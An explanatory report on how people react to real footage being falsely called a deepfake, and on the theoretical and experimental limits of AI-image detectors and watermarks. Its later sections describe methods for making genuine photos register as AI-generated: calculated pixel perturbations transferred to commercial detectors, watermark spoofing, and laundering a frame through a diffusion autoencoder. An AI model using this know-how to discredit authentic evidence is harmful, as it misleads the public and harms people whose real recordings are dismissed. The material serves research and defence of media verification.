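It is also unclear how many people stopped believing the story. Three of the experiments found no significant change in belief, but their question was vague. In the fifth, participants were asked whether the politician "really said" the words. When the politician gave no reply, 44% believed it, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. Some participants may have warmed to the politician for reasons other than doubt about the story, such as the politician's willingness to stand up to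 the press.

Loyalty affects these judgements more visibly outside the laboratory. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed replies to a March 2024 post by an Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, sharing what he alleged was a recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. The study classes the recording as a deepfake, and many people rejected it, but often for reasons unrelated to how it sounded. Distrust of the source accounted for 37% and support for the general or his army for 15.1%. People who relied on these reasons would have rejected a genuine recording just as readily.

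A forged label serves the uncertainty mechanism better than the rallying one, because it gives people who are unsure something that looks like evidence, which a denial lacks. It doesn't blame an opponent, so the politician still has to rally supporters. Someone like the official in the cash video could use both mechanisms by posting the detector's result and accusing the other party of making the fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested only statements, not labels.

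### Whether the finding on video has aged

The reassuring results on video date from 2021 and 2022, when few people had seen a realistic AI-generated clip. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the 2022 repeat. Growing awareness could explain why one reply worked the second time, but the repeat also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited its participants from a different survey platform.

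Grohmann and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that denials work poorly against video. They noted that about half of the clips in the earlier studies were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what is familiar. In their own experiment in early 2024, they showed each of 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state legislators slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine seeing it on social media with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement from the politician, either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

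Participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability higher after the false deepfake claim (4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale) than after the apology (about 3.0). Those who read the claim also rated the real footage as more likely to be manipulated, with averages of 5.21 and 4.12 for the two videos, compared with 4.09 and 3.32. The midpoint of 4 meant "undecided", so after the false claim, the average viewer of one video was only unsure whether it was manipulated.

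This is the best newer evidence on video, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Everyone in this experiment saw the footage with a reply, and an apology admits the drunkenness, so the gap could come as much from the harm of confessing as from the benefit of lying. Belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the effect on leadership ratings. The sample was small and mostly students, who could not vote for either politician and had no party loyalty to either.

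Other recent findings suggest that audiences have become quicker to suspect AI. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), researchers asked people which way they leaned when they could not decide whether an image was AI-generated. In the group that judged everyday scenes, 70.21% leaned towards AI, as did 89.31% of a second group that judged special scenarios. Both groups had just spent a session looking for AI images, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

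Yet people rarely suspect a particular video without prompting. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that Americans overwhelmingly failed to recognise synthetic political videos. Viewers who take most clips at face value but assume AI when in doubt are good targets for anyone trying to cast doubt on a real video. Denying a video probably works better now than it did in 2022, though no repeat of that year's experiment has confirmed this.

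### False labels on headlines and photographs

Experiments that use labels are closer to the case of a planted trace, because the judgement seems to come from a platform or a tool and not from the person accused. The largest of these studies, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), concerns text and reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first experiment, participants saw headlines with no labels, with correct labels on all the AI-written ones, or with labels on only half of those. In another group, called "noisy", some human-written headlines also carried the AI label.

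Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. People were as sceptical of human-written headlines with a false label as they were of real AI headlines, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In two earlier experiments, co-authored by Pennycook (2022), 4,034 Americans more often judged true headlines inaccurate when they believed AI had written them.

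However, people did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi varied the definition. Participants who learned that AI had only polished the style were not sceptical. Participants were sceptical if they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or if they got no definition, apparently because they then assumed AI had done everything. A detector's verdict on a lightly edited photograph could likewise lead people to assume that AI made the whole image. That assumption is more damaging for a photograph, because a picture is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene, whereas a headline can be true whoever wrote it.

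Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment on over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points. Labelling the messages as the work of AI or of a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the label. This apparent exception may be because people can weigh an argument for themselves, which they can't do with a picture of an event they did not see.

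Experiments on pictures have mostly used fakes. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that labels reduced belief in the images they tested, all of which were AI-generated and misleading. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, also used real photographs and deliberately mislabelled some of them. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts each, half with real photographs and half with AI images. Half of the posts of each kind made true claims. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and the third saw posts, a third of which had the wrong label or wrongly lacked one.

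Participants treated the label as a guide to whether the claim was true. They were less likely to believe true claims that came with a labelled AI image, and more likely to believe false claims that came with an unlabelled real photograph. But for true claims with real photographs, the kind of post that someone would want to discredit, the group shown wrong labels did no worse than the group shown correct ones.

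This null result is weak evidence that false labels are harmless. Each person in the mislabelled group saw six true posts with real photographs, but only two carried the false label, so the other four diluted any effect. The researchers suspect they had too few trials. They also asked participants whether the claim was true, not whether the photograph was real, and someone can believe a news story while doubting its picture.

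Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously assigned labels did lower the credibility of authentic content. Those labels warned of misinformation, a more direct accusation than "AI-generated".

### A real confession flagged as a deepfake

The experiment closest to a forged label is in Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They filmed an actor as John Carter, a fictional local official who admits in a bar to taking a bribe, apparently unaware of the camera. They also made a deepfake of the same scene. In April 2023 they showed the videos to Americans, some of whom first read a warning that the clip "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Some of those warned then watched the real recording, so their warning was false.

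Without a warning, 89.7% of those who saw the real video of Carter's confession judged him guilty because of what it showed. With the false flag, 65.8% did. A general warning that deepfakes exist also lowered the average rating of his guilt, although it did not make viewers think this video was one. The general warning's effect is close to what Schiff, Schiff and Bueno meant by informational uncertainty, but it did not require a statement from a politician.

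The effect mostly did not reappear in a September 2024 experiment, in which British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Falsely flagging the real video as AI-generated reduced the share who believed the confession only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and did not significantly change the average rating of guilt or the belief that the video was fake. Correctly flagging an AI-generated version reduced the share much more, from 87.5% to 56%.

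Viewers' explanations suggest why. Of those who correctly concluded that the flagged AI-generated video was fake, 80% pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 20% mentioned the warning. The warning seems to have prompted them to look for faults. If so, a clean real recording has some protection against a false warning, but a blurred or compressed one has less. Viewers searching the Netanyahu café video for faults mistook a cut between shots for one. Each group in these experiments had only 34 to 60 people, though, so some of the difference between the two could be chance.

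Studies with larger samples confirm that a deepfake warning weakens a video's influence without eliminating it. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed British participants a video of an AI-generated witness who accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. In their first experiment, with 1,250 people, a deepfake warning lowered judgements of his guilt, but people who saw the warning still thought him guiltier than those who never saw the video. The researchers also gave the witness an Indian accent, expecting listeners' prejudice to make her less credible, but participants believed her slightly more.

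PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' image. If viewers react to genuine footage in the same way, an official who gets it labelled fake could make people doubt it and still lose votes.

### How far people trust the tool

Clark and Lewandowsky's flag gave no source or evidence, though it appeared to come from the social media platform. A SynthID result names a company, and anyone can repeat the test. None of these experiments showed people a real recording together with a positive detector result, so it is only an inference that such apparent proof would be more persuasive than a flag.

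Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups with 18 people before their survey. Many participants assumed that platforms would use detectors to find AI images, but some doubted that an AI could reliably judge another AI, or worried that whoever chose the training data could decide what got flagged. Many preferred signed metadata, and some were surprised at how easily it can be stripped. Several were fairly confident in their preferred method, but individual participants struggled to pick one they could trust.

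People were less worried about real pictures wrongly labelled as AI-made than about AI-made pictures with no label. Half of the focus group participants thought the missing label was worse, and a few hadn't realised that a real picture could get an AI label. Some thought false labels would be easy to spot because other pictures of the same event would exist, but one group saw a danger for historical photographs, such as those of the Holocaust. In the survey, 17.4% said a false label on a human-made image was the worse error, 33.6% said an unlabelled AI image was, and 47.5% said the two were equally bad.

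Even among participants who had seen only correct labels, 48.9% thought that some real images had been mislabelled, although the question may have planted the idea. Scepticism that might lead people to doubt a forged watermark would also lead them to doubt a genuine one.

### Mock jurors

There is much less evidence about jurors. A researcher quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) fears that jurors will give authentic video little or no weight if lawyers keep calling real footage fake. Above the Law, a legal news site, says there is "precious little study" of how video affects decisions in court. It adds that people often interpret a video to fit what they already believe, and that playback speed alone can make an act look more deliberate.

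The most realistic exercise took place in September 2023. Researchers on a project called TRUE recorded a fictional criminal trial built around a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, showed it to mock jurors and analysed the language of their deliberations. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* reports that jurors generally took footage shot by ordinary people to be authentic. This suggests that jurors start out inclined to believe a bystander's video, or did in 2023. Because the study analysed how jurors talked, it can't show how many votes a deepfake allegation would change.

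A newer experiment, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), asked 136 adults without forensic training to sort images of the kind used as evidence into real, synthetic or unsure. It measures how well people detect fakes unaided, but the deepfake defence depends on how they respond when a lawyer tells them a real picture is fake.

Until someone runs that experiment, the false flag on John Carter's confession is the nearest substitute, but it differs from a trial. Jurors would hear from the person who filmed the video and could discuss it with each other, which should make them more likely to believe a genuine recording. But a criminal jury has to be sure of guilt, while Carter's viewers only had to say whether he seemed guilty. A juror who thinks the confession is probably real, but can't explain away a positive detector result, may have to acquit.

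## What theory allows and rules out

A juror who can't explain away a positive detector result needs to know how much weight to give it. Part of the answer comes from arithmetic, and the rest from theorems about what any detector can do, however well built.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose fact-checkers receive 1,000 disputed clips, 300 AI-made and 700 real. Their detector flags 95% of the AI-made clips (285) and 2% of the real ones (14). So 14 of the 299 flagged clips, or 4.7%, are real.

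Now suppose that people who want to discredit real clips try to disguise 100 of them as AI-made and succeed with 80. The detector also flags 2% of the other 600 real clips, which adds 12. As a result, 92 of the 377 flagged clips are real, or 24.4%. A test on ordinary clips would still show an error rate of 2%.

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag an AI-made clip than a real one. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Without the adversary, the ratio is 95 to 2, or 47.5, so a positive result raises the odds that a clip is AI-made from 3:7 to about 20:1. With the adversary, the detector flags 13.1% of the real clips, so the ratio drops to about 7 and a positive result raises the odds to only about 3:1.

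Reducing the detector's false flags on ordinary clips hardly helps. If it wrongly flagged only one ordinary clip in a million, 80 of the 365 flagged clips (21.9%) would still be real. The number of disguised clips matters much more. With 10 disguised clips instead of 100, and the same success rate, about 7% of the flagged clips would be real. Nobody knows the true number, and it surely varies from case to case. A video of an official taking cash is a much likelier target than a stranger's holiday photo, especially if the official's allies have had access to the file.

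A watermark detector's false-positive rate does not cover forgeries. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, defines the rate as the probability that the detector flags any fixed file when the provider's secret key is chosen at random. The definition assumes that the file is independent of the key, but a forger's file depends on the key because the forger has studied pictures that carry the mark.

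### The limit on classifiers

A classifier works only as far as AI-made files differ from real ones. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved how well the best possible detector can do for a given amount of difference. They were writing about text, but their proof holds for any two sources, including cameras and image generators:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

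AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-made file a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. It is the largest difference, across all sets of possible files, between the chance that the generator produces a file in the set and the chance that a camera does. It is 0 if the two sources behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same file.

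The files a detector flags are themselves a set, so the share of AI-made files it flags can exceed the share of real files it flags by at most TV. The fact-checkers' detector, which flags 95% of AI-made files and 2% of real ones, is therefore possible only if TV is at least 0.93. Applying the same limit at every threshold gives the formula. With a TV of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of about 0.55.

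The limit applies in both directions, because TV shrinks whether generated files become more like real ones or real files become more like generated ones. Sadasivan and colleagues worried about generators that imitate people ever more closely. But people who launder real photos make real files more like generated ones, and so do phone makers who build AI enhancement into their cameras. The cap also limits how far a detector can reduce both kinds of error at once. If TV is 0.6, a detector that misses only 5% of AI-made files must wrongly flag at least 35% of real ones. Pressure to catch more fakes then harms people whose genuine recordings are flagged.

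The theorem does not establish how large TV is between today's photographs and generated pictures. Sadasivan and colleagues claim that TV is shrinking, but they support this with small simulations and with GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose larger versions came closer to human text. These results are weak evidence about images in 2026.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if a detector can examine many independent samples from the same source, the total variation distance between the human-written and AI-generated collections approaches 1 exponentially fast, so even a tiny difference eventually becomes detectable. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), compares this result with the earlier bound. The two are compatible because the bound applies to everything the detector examines, so it loosens as independent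 samples are added. This helps a platform judge an account with a thousand posts, but it helps much less with a single disputed photo. A video has many frames, but they are not independent, and if somebody has laundered the whole video, extra frames only make the model's traces clearer.

Training a classifier to ignore small changes might stop light tampering from flipping its verdict. But Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved that this robustness limits how well a detector can separate real pictures from fake ones. They call a detector robust if it nearly always gives the same verdict after somebody adds random noise to its internal description of a picture. If a real picture and a fake one are so alike that the noise makes them indistinguishable, a robust detector can't give them different verdicts. For a detector whose verdict never changes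 under the noise, their limit has the same form as the one above, with TV replaced by a quantity that falls as the tolerated noise grows. They also trained face-forgery classifiers to tolerate increasing amounts of noise, and AUROC fell as the tolerance rose.

### Missed marks and false marks

A watermark avoids the first of these limits by deliberately adding a difference between marked and unmarked pictures. The two can then be far apart in total variation, so detection can in principle be almost perfect, but an attacker can shrink that difference.

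Saberi and colleagues studied this with a process called diffusion purification, in which an attacker adds random noise to a picture and has a diffusion model remove it. They defined the *evasion error* as the share of marked pictures that the detector misses and the *spoofing error* as the share of unmarked pictures in which it finds a mark. After purification, the two errors obey this limit:

evasion error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf( √a · W / (2√(2(1 − a))) )

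Here *a* measures how much of the original picture remains when the noise is strongest. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn the unmarked pictures, as a group, into the marked ones. The function erf rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A faint mark has a small *W*, so erf stays near 0 and the two errors must add up to nearly 1, which is about as bad as guessing.

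The operator of the detector can only trade one kind of error for another. A strict threshold misses AI pictures that someone has purified to try to remove their marks, and loosening the threshold to catch those pictures flags more real photographs. The theorem describes this tradeoff but does not provide a way to discredit a real photo. In practice, purification made marked pictures harder to detect but did not reliably make unmarked ones look marked.

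The limit does not constrain marks that change a picture a lot. By the researchers' measure, marked and unmarked versions differed by an average of 4.19 for RivaGAN, a faint watermark, and by 117.58 for Tree-Ring, a semantic watermark. Purification did little harm to Tree-Ring, so the researchers trained their own classifier on thousands of marked and unmarked pictures, then altered new pictures slightly to fool it. The same alterations fooled Tree-Ring's own detector, which they did not need to query. Its AUROC fell to 0.14, where 0.5 is guessing, so it usually scored the altered unmarked pictures higher than the altered marked ones.

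They also ran an experiment on spoofing alone. They had the watermarking systems mark pictures of random noise, then blended that noise into real photographs. Every detector they tested became less accurate because it found the noise's watermark in the photographs. RivaGAN was the most resistant, although some of its pictures could be spoofed even when the detector was set to allow few false alarms. The forger needed no secret key, only the ability to have a picture marked. The results show that robustness to editing and resistance to forgery are separate properties. However, all the watermarks were academic ones from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment leaves open how newer commercial watermarks would perform. The section after next covers later forgery attacks.

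### Why a mark that survives editing can end up on the wrong picture

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) treat robustness and security as equally essential in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*. A watermark is *robust* if the detector still finds it after changes such as compression, cropping or added noise. It is *secure* if only authorised parties can embed it. They argue that even a robust mark is unreliable without security, because attackers can copy it from a legitimate picture onto a harmful one.

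Cryptographers call a stricter version of security *unforgeability*. In *SoK*'s definition, the attacker may request as many marked outputs as they like from the provider's model, and wins if they then produce a different file that passes the check. The scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

A robust detector cannot meet this definition, because it is designed to accept files that differ from the provider's outputs. An attacker can take a marked output, make it harmful with a small edit, and blame the model. The detector measures how much of the signal remains, which has little to do with meaning. Shrinking a photo for a messaging app changes almost every pixel but not the meaning, while changing a face or the name on a document changes few pixels and can reverse the meaning.

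The same weakness lets someone discredit a real recording. An attacker could paste the official and the envelope of cash from the genuine video into a marked AI picture of an empty office. If enough of the background keeps its signal, the detector finds an authentic mark even though the only important part of the picture is real.

*SoK* describes two ways around the conflict. The provider can embed one watermark and offer two checks. A robust detection check catches AI content even after editing, and an unforgeable attribution check accepts only exact copies of what the model produced. Only passing the attribution check would count as grounds for blaming the provider. But a platform's routine compression makes a file fail the attribution check, and most disputed pictures have been through a platform.

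Alternatively, the definition can count a file as a forgery only if it is *dissimilar* to the provider's outputs. A resized copy of an output is then not a forgery, but a real photo with a copied mark is. A reliable test of similarity is hard to build.

### Secret keys and public checks

Most watermarks use the same secret key to embed the mark and to detect it. A newspaper that had the key to check pictures itself could also add the mark to them, so the provider keeps the detector on its own servers and the public has to trust the provider's results.

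*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) gives a method for making such watermarks with provable guarantees. A generative model uses random numbers to produce each output. The method replaces these with codewords that look random to anyone without the decoding key. To check a file, the detector estimates which random numbers produced it and tests whether they are close to a codeword. The estimate can be wrong in many places, because the codes can tolerate any fixed fraction of flipped bits below one half. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can tell marked outputs from unmarked ones, however many they collect.

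The forger in Wang and colleagues' study of semantic watermarks relied on this tolerance.

Christ and Gunn also built a public-key version. The name can mislead, because the public key only lets people plant the mark, and reading it still takes a private key. A journalist who wants to verify a photo needs the reverse, where only the provider can add the mark and anyone can check for it, as with digital signatures.

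*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) hides a digital signature in generated text, making the mark publicly checkable and unforgeable. But a signature takes up many words, and an attacker can easily destroy it. For pictures, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, started with an equally fragile scheme that hides a signature in the least significant bit of each colour value. They then asked whether a mark could be robust, unforgeable and publicly checkable all at once.

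They proved that it could, given suitable parts. The provider computes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture shows and barely changes under ordinary editing. It signs the embedding and hides both in the picture with a robust watermark. Anyone can extract them, check the signature with the public key, and compute the picture's embedding again to see whether it matches the signed one. If a forger copies the watermark onto a real photo, the signature is still valid, but the signed embedding doesn't match the photo. To succeed, the forger has to break the signature or find a real photo whose embedding matches that of the marked picture.

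Current embedding models make the second option easy. On ordinary pictures, the best version of SSCD, a model for spotting copied images, separated altered copies from unrelated pictures with an AUROC of 0.986. After an attacker made small pixel changes, the AUROC fell to 0.057, so the model nearly always rated unrelated pictures as more alike than copies. Fairoze and colleagues found that better models were somewhat more robust, but an attacker could efficiently break every model they tested.

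A similar failure happened after Apple put a model called NeuralHash on its users' devices in 2021 to recognise known images of child abuse. Researchers soon found ways to make unrelated pictures match those images. The section on watermarks tied to their content covers newer attempts.

### How a public detector helps a forger

Without such a scheme, a provider that wants to let the public check pictures has to let them query its secret-key detector. An attacker can then run the oracle attack that daily quotas are meant to limit. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that a watermark can stay robust against such an attacker only if its underlying code withstands someone who can query the decoder, a stronger requirement than correcting accidental errors.

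How much the oracle helps an attacker depends on what it reveals. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured this for text by trying to make a watermark detector attribute 1,000 human-written answers to an AI model. The table gives the success rate when the attacker had another model rewrite the answers, for two watermarking methods that use a single key.

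| What the attacker can see | Gumbel-max watermark | Maryland watermark |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| A score for each word or word fragment | 20.8% | 78.6% |

A yes-or-no answer barely helped the forger, because it doesn't show whether a failed attempt came close. An overall score for the text is almost as useful as word-by-word scores, since the forger can change one word and see how the total moves. A yes-or-no answer was more useful to people who wanted to remove a mark, because it showed them when to stop editing.

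These results come from text and may not carry over to pictures. An image forger can start with a marked picture and gradually make it more like the real photo, checking at each step that the mark is still there. A yes-or-no verdict is informative throughout this process, whereas the forgers in the text experiment began with unmarked answers. A daily query limit slows this search, and a tool that also reported the mark's strength or location would speed it up.

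Milis and colleagues propose that a provider watermark text with two keys, release a detector for one and keep the other private. A forger guided by the public detector strengthens the public signal but can't detect the private one, creating an imbalance that the provider can test for. When forgers swapped individual words, almost all of their texts passed the public detector. The provider's private tests caught most of these forgeries, but forgers who knew about the tests and held back got as many as 44.7% of their texts past them.

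With this defence, the public sees the false verdict at once, but only the provider can overturn it. Someone whose real recording has been discredited therefore depends on a company that may answer slowly or not at all.

### Marks that are true but misleading

Even if researchers solved all these problems and a provider had a watermark that nobody could forge, the official could still run the bystander's video, or a frame from it, through that provider's own editing tool. The tool would add an authentic mark, as Google Photos does.

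Unforgeability does not help here. *SoK* defines a forgery as a file that passes the check although the provider's system never produced it. The system did produce the official's copy, so the copy is not a forgery. A stronger key or a better signature only makes it more certain that the picture passed through the tool, not that the tool invented the scene.

Sadasivan and colleagues describe a parallel case in text. Some detectors store everything a model writes and check whether a disputed text resembles any of it. A malicious teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's essay. The detector would store the paraphrase and then attribute the student's own essay to AI. This worked every time in their experiments.

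A watermark is less dangerous in one respect, because it marks only the copy and not the student's essay or the bystander's video. Some providers look for AI images by storing fingerprints of their outputs and matching new images that resemble them, and this method would have the same weakness as the text store.

Some watermarks can carry a short message, so providers could reduce the confusion by using different messages for "generated from a text prompt" and "made from an uploaded picture". Readers who saw the second message would know that an earlier picture existed, but not whether the tool had brightened the sky or added the envelope of cash.

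An earlier original can settle that, but an unmarked copy alone is not enough. The official can claim that the marked version came first and that the bystander removed the watermark, which is plausible because people do this. The bystander has to show that the unmarked file is older, for example with a copy that a newspaper received before the marked version appeared, or with evidence that ties the file to the phone's camera.

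The other answer is to record what the tool changed. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where in a picture the edits occurred and, when possible, thumbnails of the pictures that went into it. A viewer could then see that the input was the bystander's frame and that the edit was trivial. An attacker will strip a record attached to the file and leave the more durable watermark in place. Young and colleagues therefore favour a watermark that carries an identifier, which a checker can use to retrieve the signed record from the provider. Signed records have their own version of the true-mark problem, which the section on cameras and editing tools covers.

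## Laboratory tests on AI-image classifiers

A classifier looks for traces that image generators leave by accident, rather than a hidden signal or signed record. Similar operations can leave similar traces in a real photo. An attacker can use this to make a real photo look AI-generated, either by making a small calculated change to its pixels or by running it through part of a generator. Researchers have tested both methods on still images, so their results may not apply to video or sound.

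### The traces that classifiers learn

Most image generators work on a small version of a picture and then enlarge it. Enlarging, or *upsampling*, adds new pixels, whose values the network computes from the few it already has. Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues (2022) explain how this leaves a pattern in *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints*.

Early generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, enlarged pictures by sliding a small grid of weights across them. If the grid is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, its successive positions overlap on every second pixel. Those pixels receive two contributions and the others receive one, which leaves a faint checkerboard. Later GANs filled in the new pixels from their neighbours before applying the weights, which removed the visible checkerboard but still left a regular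 pattern.

The pattern is easier to find in the picture's *frequency spectrum*, which records how strongly the picture varies at each scale, from gradual changes such as the shading of a sky to rapid ones such as strands of hair. A pattern that repeats every few pixels strengthens the same frequencies in every picture, so it can appear as isolated peaks in the average of many spectra. Wesselkamp and colleagues averaged 5,000 spectra for each of four GANs and found that each GAN had its own pattern. Researchers call this pattern the generator's fingerprint, by analogy with a camera's fingerprint.

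Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion have a similar last stage. They build the picture as a compact grid of numbers, and a network called the *decoder* turns the grid into pixels. The decoder's upsampling leaves its own traces, known as decoder artefacts.

A classifier learns from examples which traces to use. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) consider this a weakness in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*. A classifier that separates real photos from AI images often has only faint statistical differences to use, unlike one that separates cats from dogs, which can use large, meaningful ones. The faint differences also shrink as generators improve.

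### A small calculated change to the pixels

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to a file, calculated to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Someone who wants to discredit a real photo has to solve this problem:

find the δ that maximises f(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the photo and *f* is the classifier's score, which rises as a picture looks more AI-made. The change to the photo is δ, and ‖δ‖ is its size, often measured as the largest change to any single colour value. The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each one change by at most 8. The attack succeeds if the score crosses the threshold for "AI-made".

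Such small changes work because their effects add up across the many values in a picture. A simple classifier might multiply each value by a weight and add up the results, with weights that are equal in size but differ in sign. A 512×512 colour picture has 786,432 values. Random noise raises the score at about half of them and lowers it at the rest, so most of its effect cancels out. A calculated change raises the score at every value, so it moves the score about 887 times (the square root of 786,432) as far as random noise of the same strength typically would. Real classifiers are more complicated, but the example shows why a detector that classifies grainy photos correctly may still fail on one that someone has deliberately altered.

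Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, measured how little an attacker with a full copy of a classifier has to change a picture to fool it. Other researchers had trained the classifier on 720,000 pictures, half real and half from a single GAN. Most of the attacks disguised generated pictures as real, but one disguised real photos as generated. Carlini and Farid altered pixels by the smallest possible amount, one step in 255, and counted how many they had to alter before the classifier misjudged half the pictures. They had to alter 1% of the pixels in generated pictures and just under 7% in real photos, or about 3,500 of the 50,000 pixels in each photo.

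Carlini and Farid were somewhat surprised that real photos were harder to disguise than AI-generated ones, though the changes were still too small to see. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the classifier predates today's diffusion models. They also did not test whether an attacker without a copy of the classifier could make real photos look fake.

Mavali and colleagues altered real images to pass as AI-generated, and AI-generated images to pass as real, without access to the newer detectors they were trying to fool. They calculated the changes on other detectors that anyone can download. Changes calculated on a single detector usually transferred poorly to others, unless both were built on the same base model. Changes calculated on several detectors at once, and designed to tolerate resizing, transferred very well. On a set of real photos and Stable Diffusion images,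 the average AUROC of four detectors fell from 0.980 to 0.041, where 0.5 is guessing.

Shrinking and compressing the pictures, much as social media platforms do, raised the AUROC only to 0.113. Degrading them much more heavily raised it to 0.478, but also lowered the detectors' average AUROC to about 0.71 even without an attack.

AUROC combines both kinds of error, so these figures do not show how many real photos were misclassified as AI-made. The team reported accuracy on real and generated images separately for Hive, the commercial detector that misjudged the video of Netanyahu in a café. The attack reduced Hive's accuracy on real photos from 99% to 52%, and on generated pictures from 96% to 84%. When the researchers halved the permitted change, Hive still classified only 61% of the real photos correctly. The company confirmed the findings.

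The Hive test is the most direct evidence that a calculated change can make a commercial tool call real photos AI-made, but it used only about 100 real photos. Its result is also the opposite of Carlini and Farid's finding that real photos were harder to disguise than AI-generated images, so which kind is easier to disguise may depend on the detector and its threshold. Mavali and colleagues suggest that the added noise resembles the artefacts of synthetic images. If so, some of Hive's errors may come from fine noise in general and not from how the noise was calculated. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would have settled this, but the Hive test did not include one.

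Limiting how often people can use a detector does little to stop this attack, because the attacker calculates the changes on other detectors and needs the target only once, to check the result. A method that learned from up to 500 queries to the target was one of the least effective in the study. Another method used a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any picture without further calculation, and one version was designed to make real photos look fake. It was less effective than changes tailored to each picture, and social media processing weakened it further.

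Mavali and colleagues partly defended one detector by rebuilding it on a base model that other researchers had trained to ignore small calculated changes. Under the strongest attack, the original's AUROC was almost zero, while the two rebuilt versions scored 0.69 and 0.76. On untouched pictures, the original scored 0.91 and the rebuilt versions scored 0.88 and 0.84, so the version that best withstood the attack was the least accurate on these.

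Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, calculated changes designed to survive the resizing, compression and screenshots a picture may go through on a platform. They confined the changes to a strip across the top or bottom of the picture, where a meme might have its caption. They tested only whether generated pictures could pass as real, not the reverse. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.705, and 78% of the generated pictures passed as real. A second analysis in the paper, which includes confidence intervals, found a much smaller effect, with an AUROC of 0.938 and 35.6% passing as real.

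Someone could in principle use the same calculation to make a detector label a real photo "AI-made", but Budhkar and colleagues do not show that it would work equally well on real photos. Someone discrediting a real photo may not need the change to survive being uploaded to a platform, because they can run the prepared file through a detector before posting it and publish a screenshot of the result.

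### Laundering a photo through an autoencoder

An attacker can launder an image without knowing anything about the detector. The method uses the *autoencoder* of a model such as Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder consists of the decoder and a matching encoder that turns pictures into the compact grid.

Suppose the official's allies have a frame from the bystander's video, cropped to 512×512 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the frame contains 786,432 values. The encoder reduces the frame to a 64×64 grid and keeps four numbers for each point, which represents a block of 8×8 pixels. That leaves 16,384 values, one forty-eighth of the original number.

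The scene survives because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly alike, so those 192 values contain far less information than their number suggests. The model's developers trained the encoder and decoder together to reproduce pictures accurately, so the encoder keeps what matters most for this, such as colours, edges and shading, and the decoder fills in the kind of texture it learned from many other pictures. In the rebuilt frame, the official, the contractor and the envelope are all where they were, and a viewer would struggle to see any difference.

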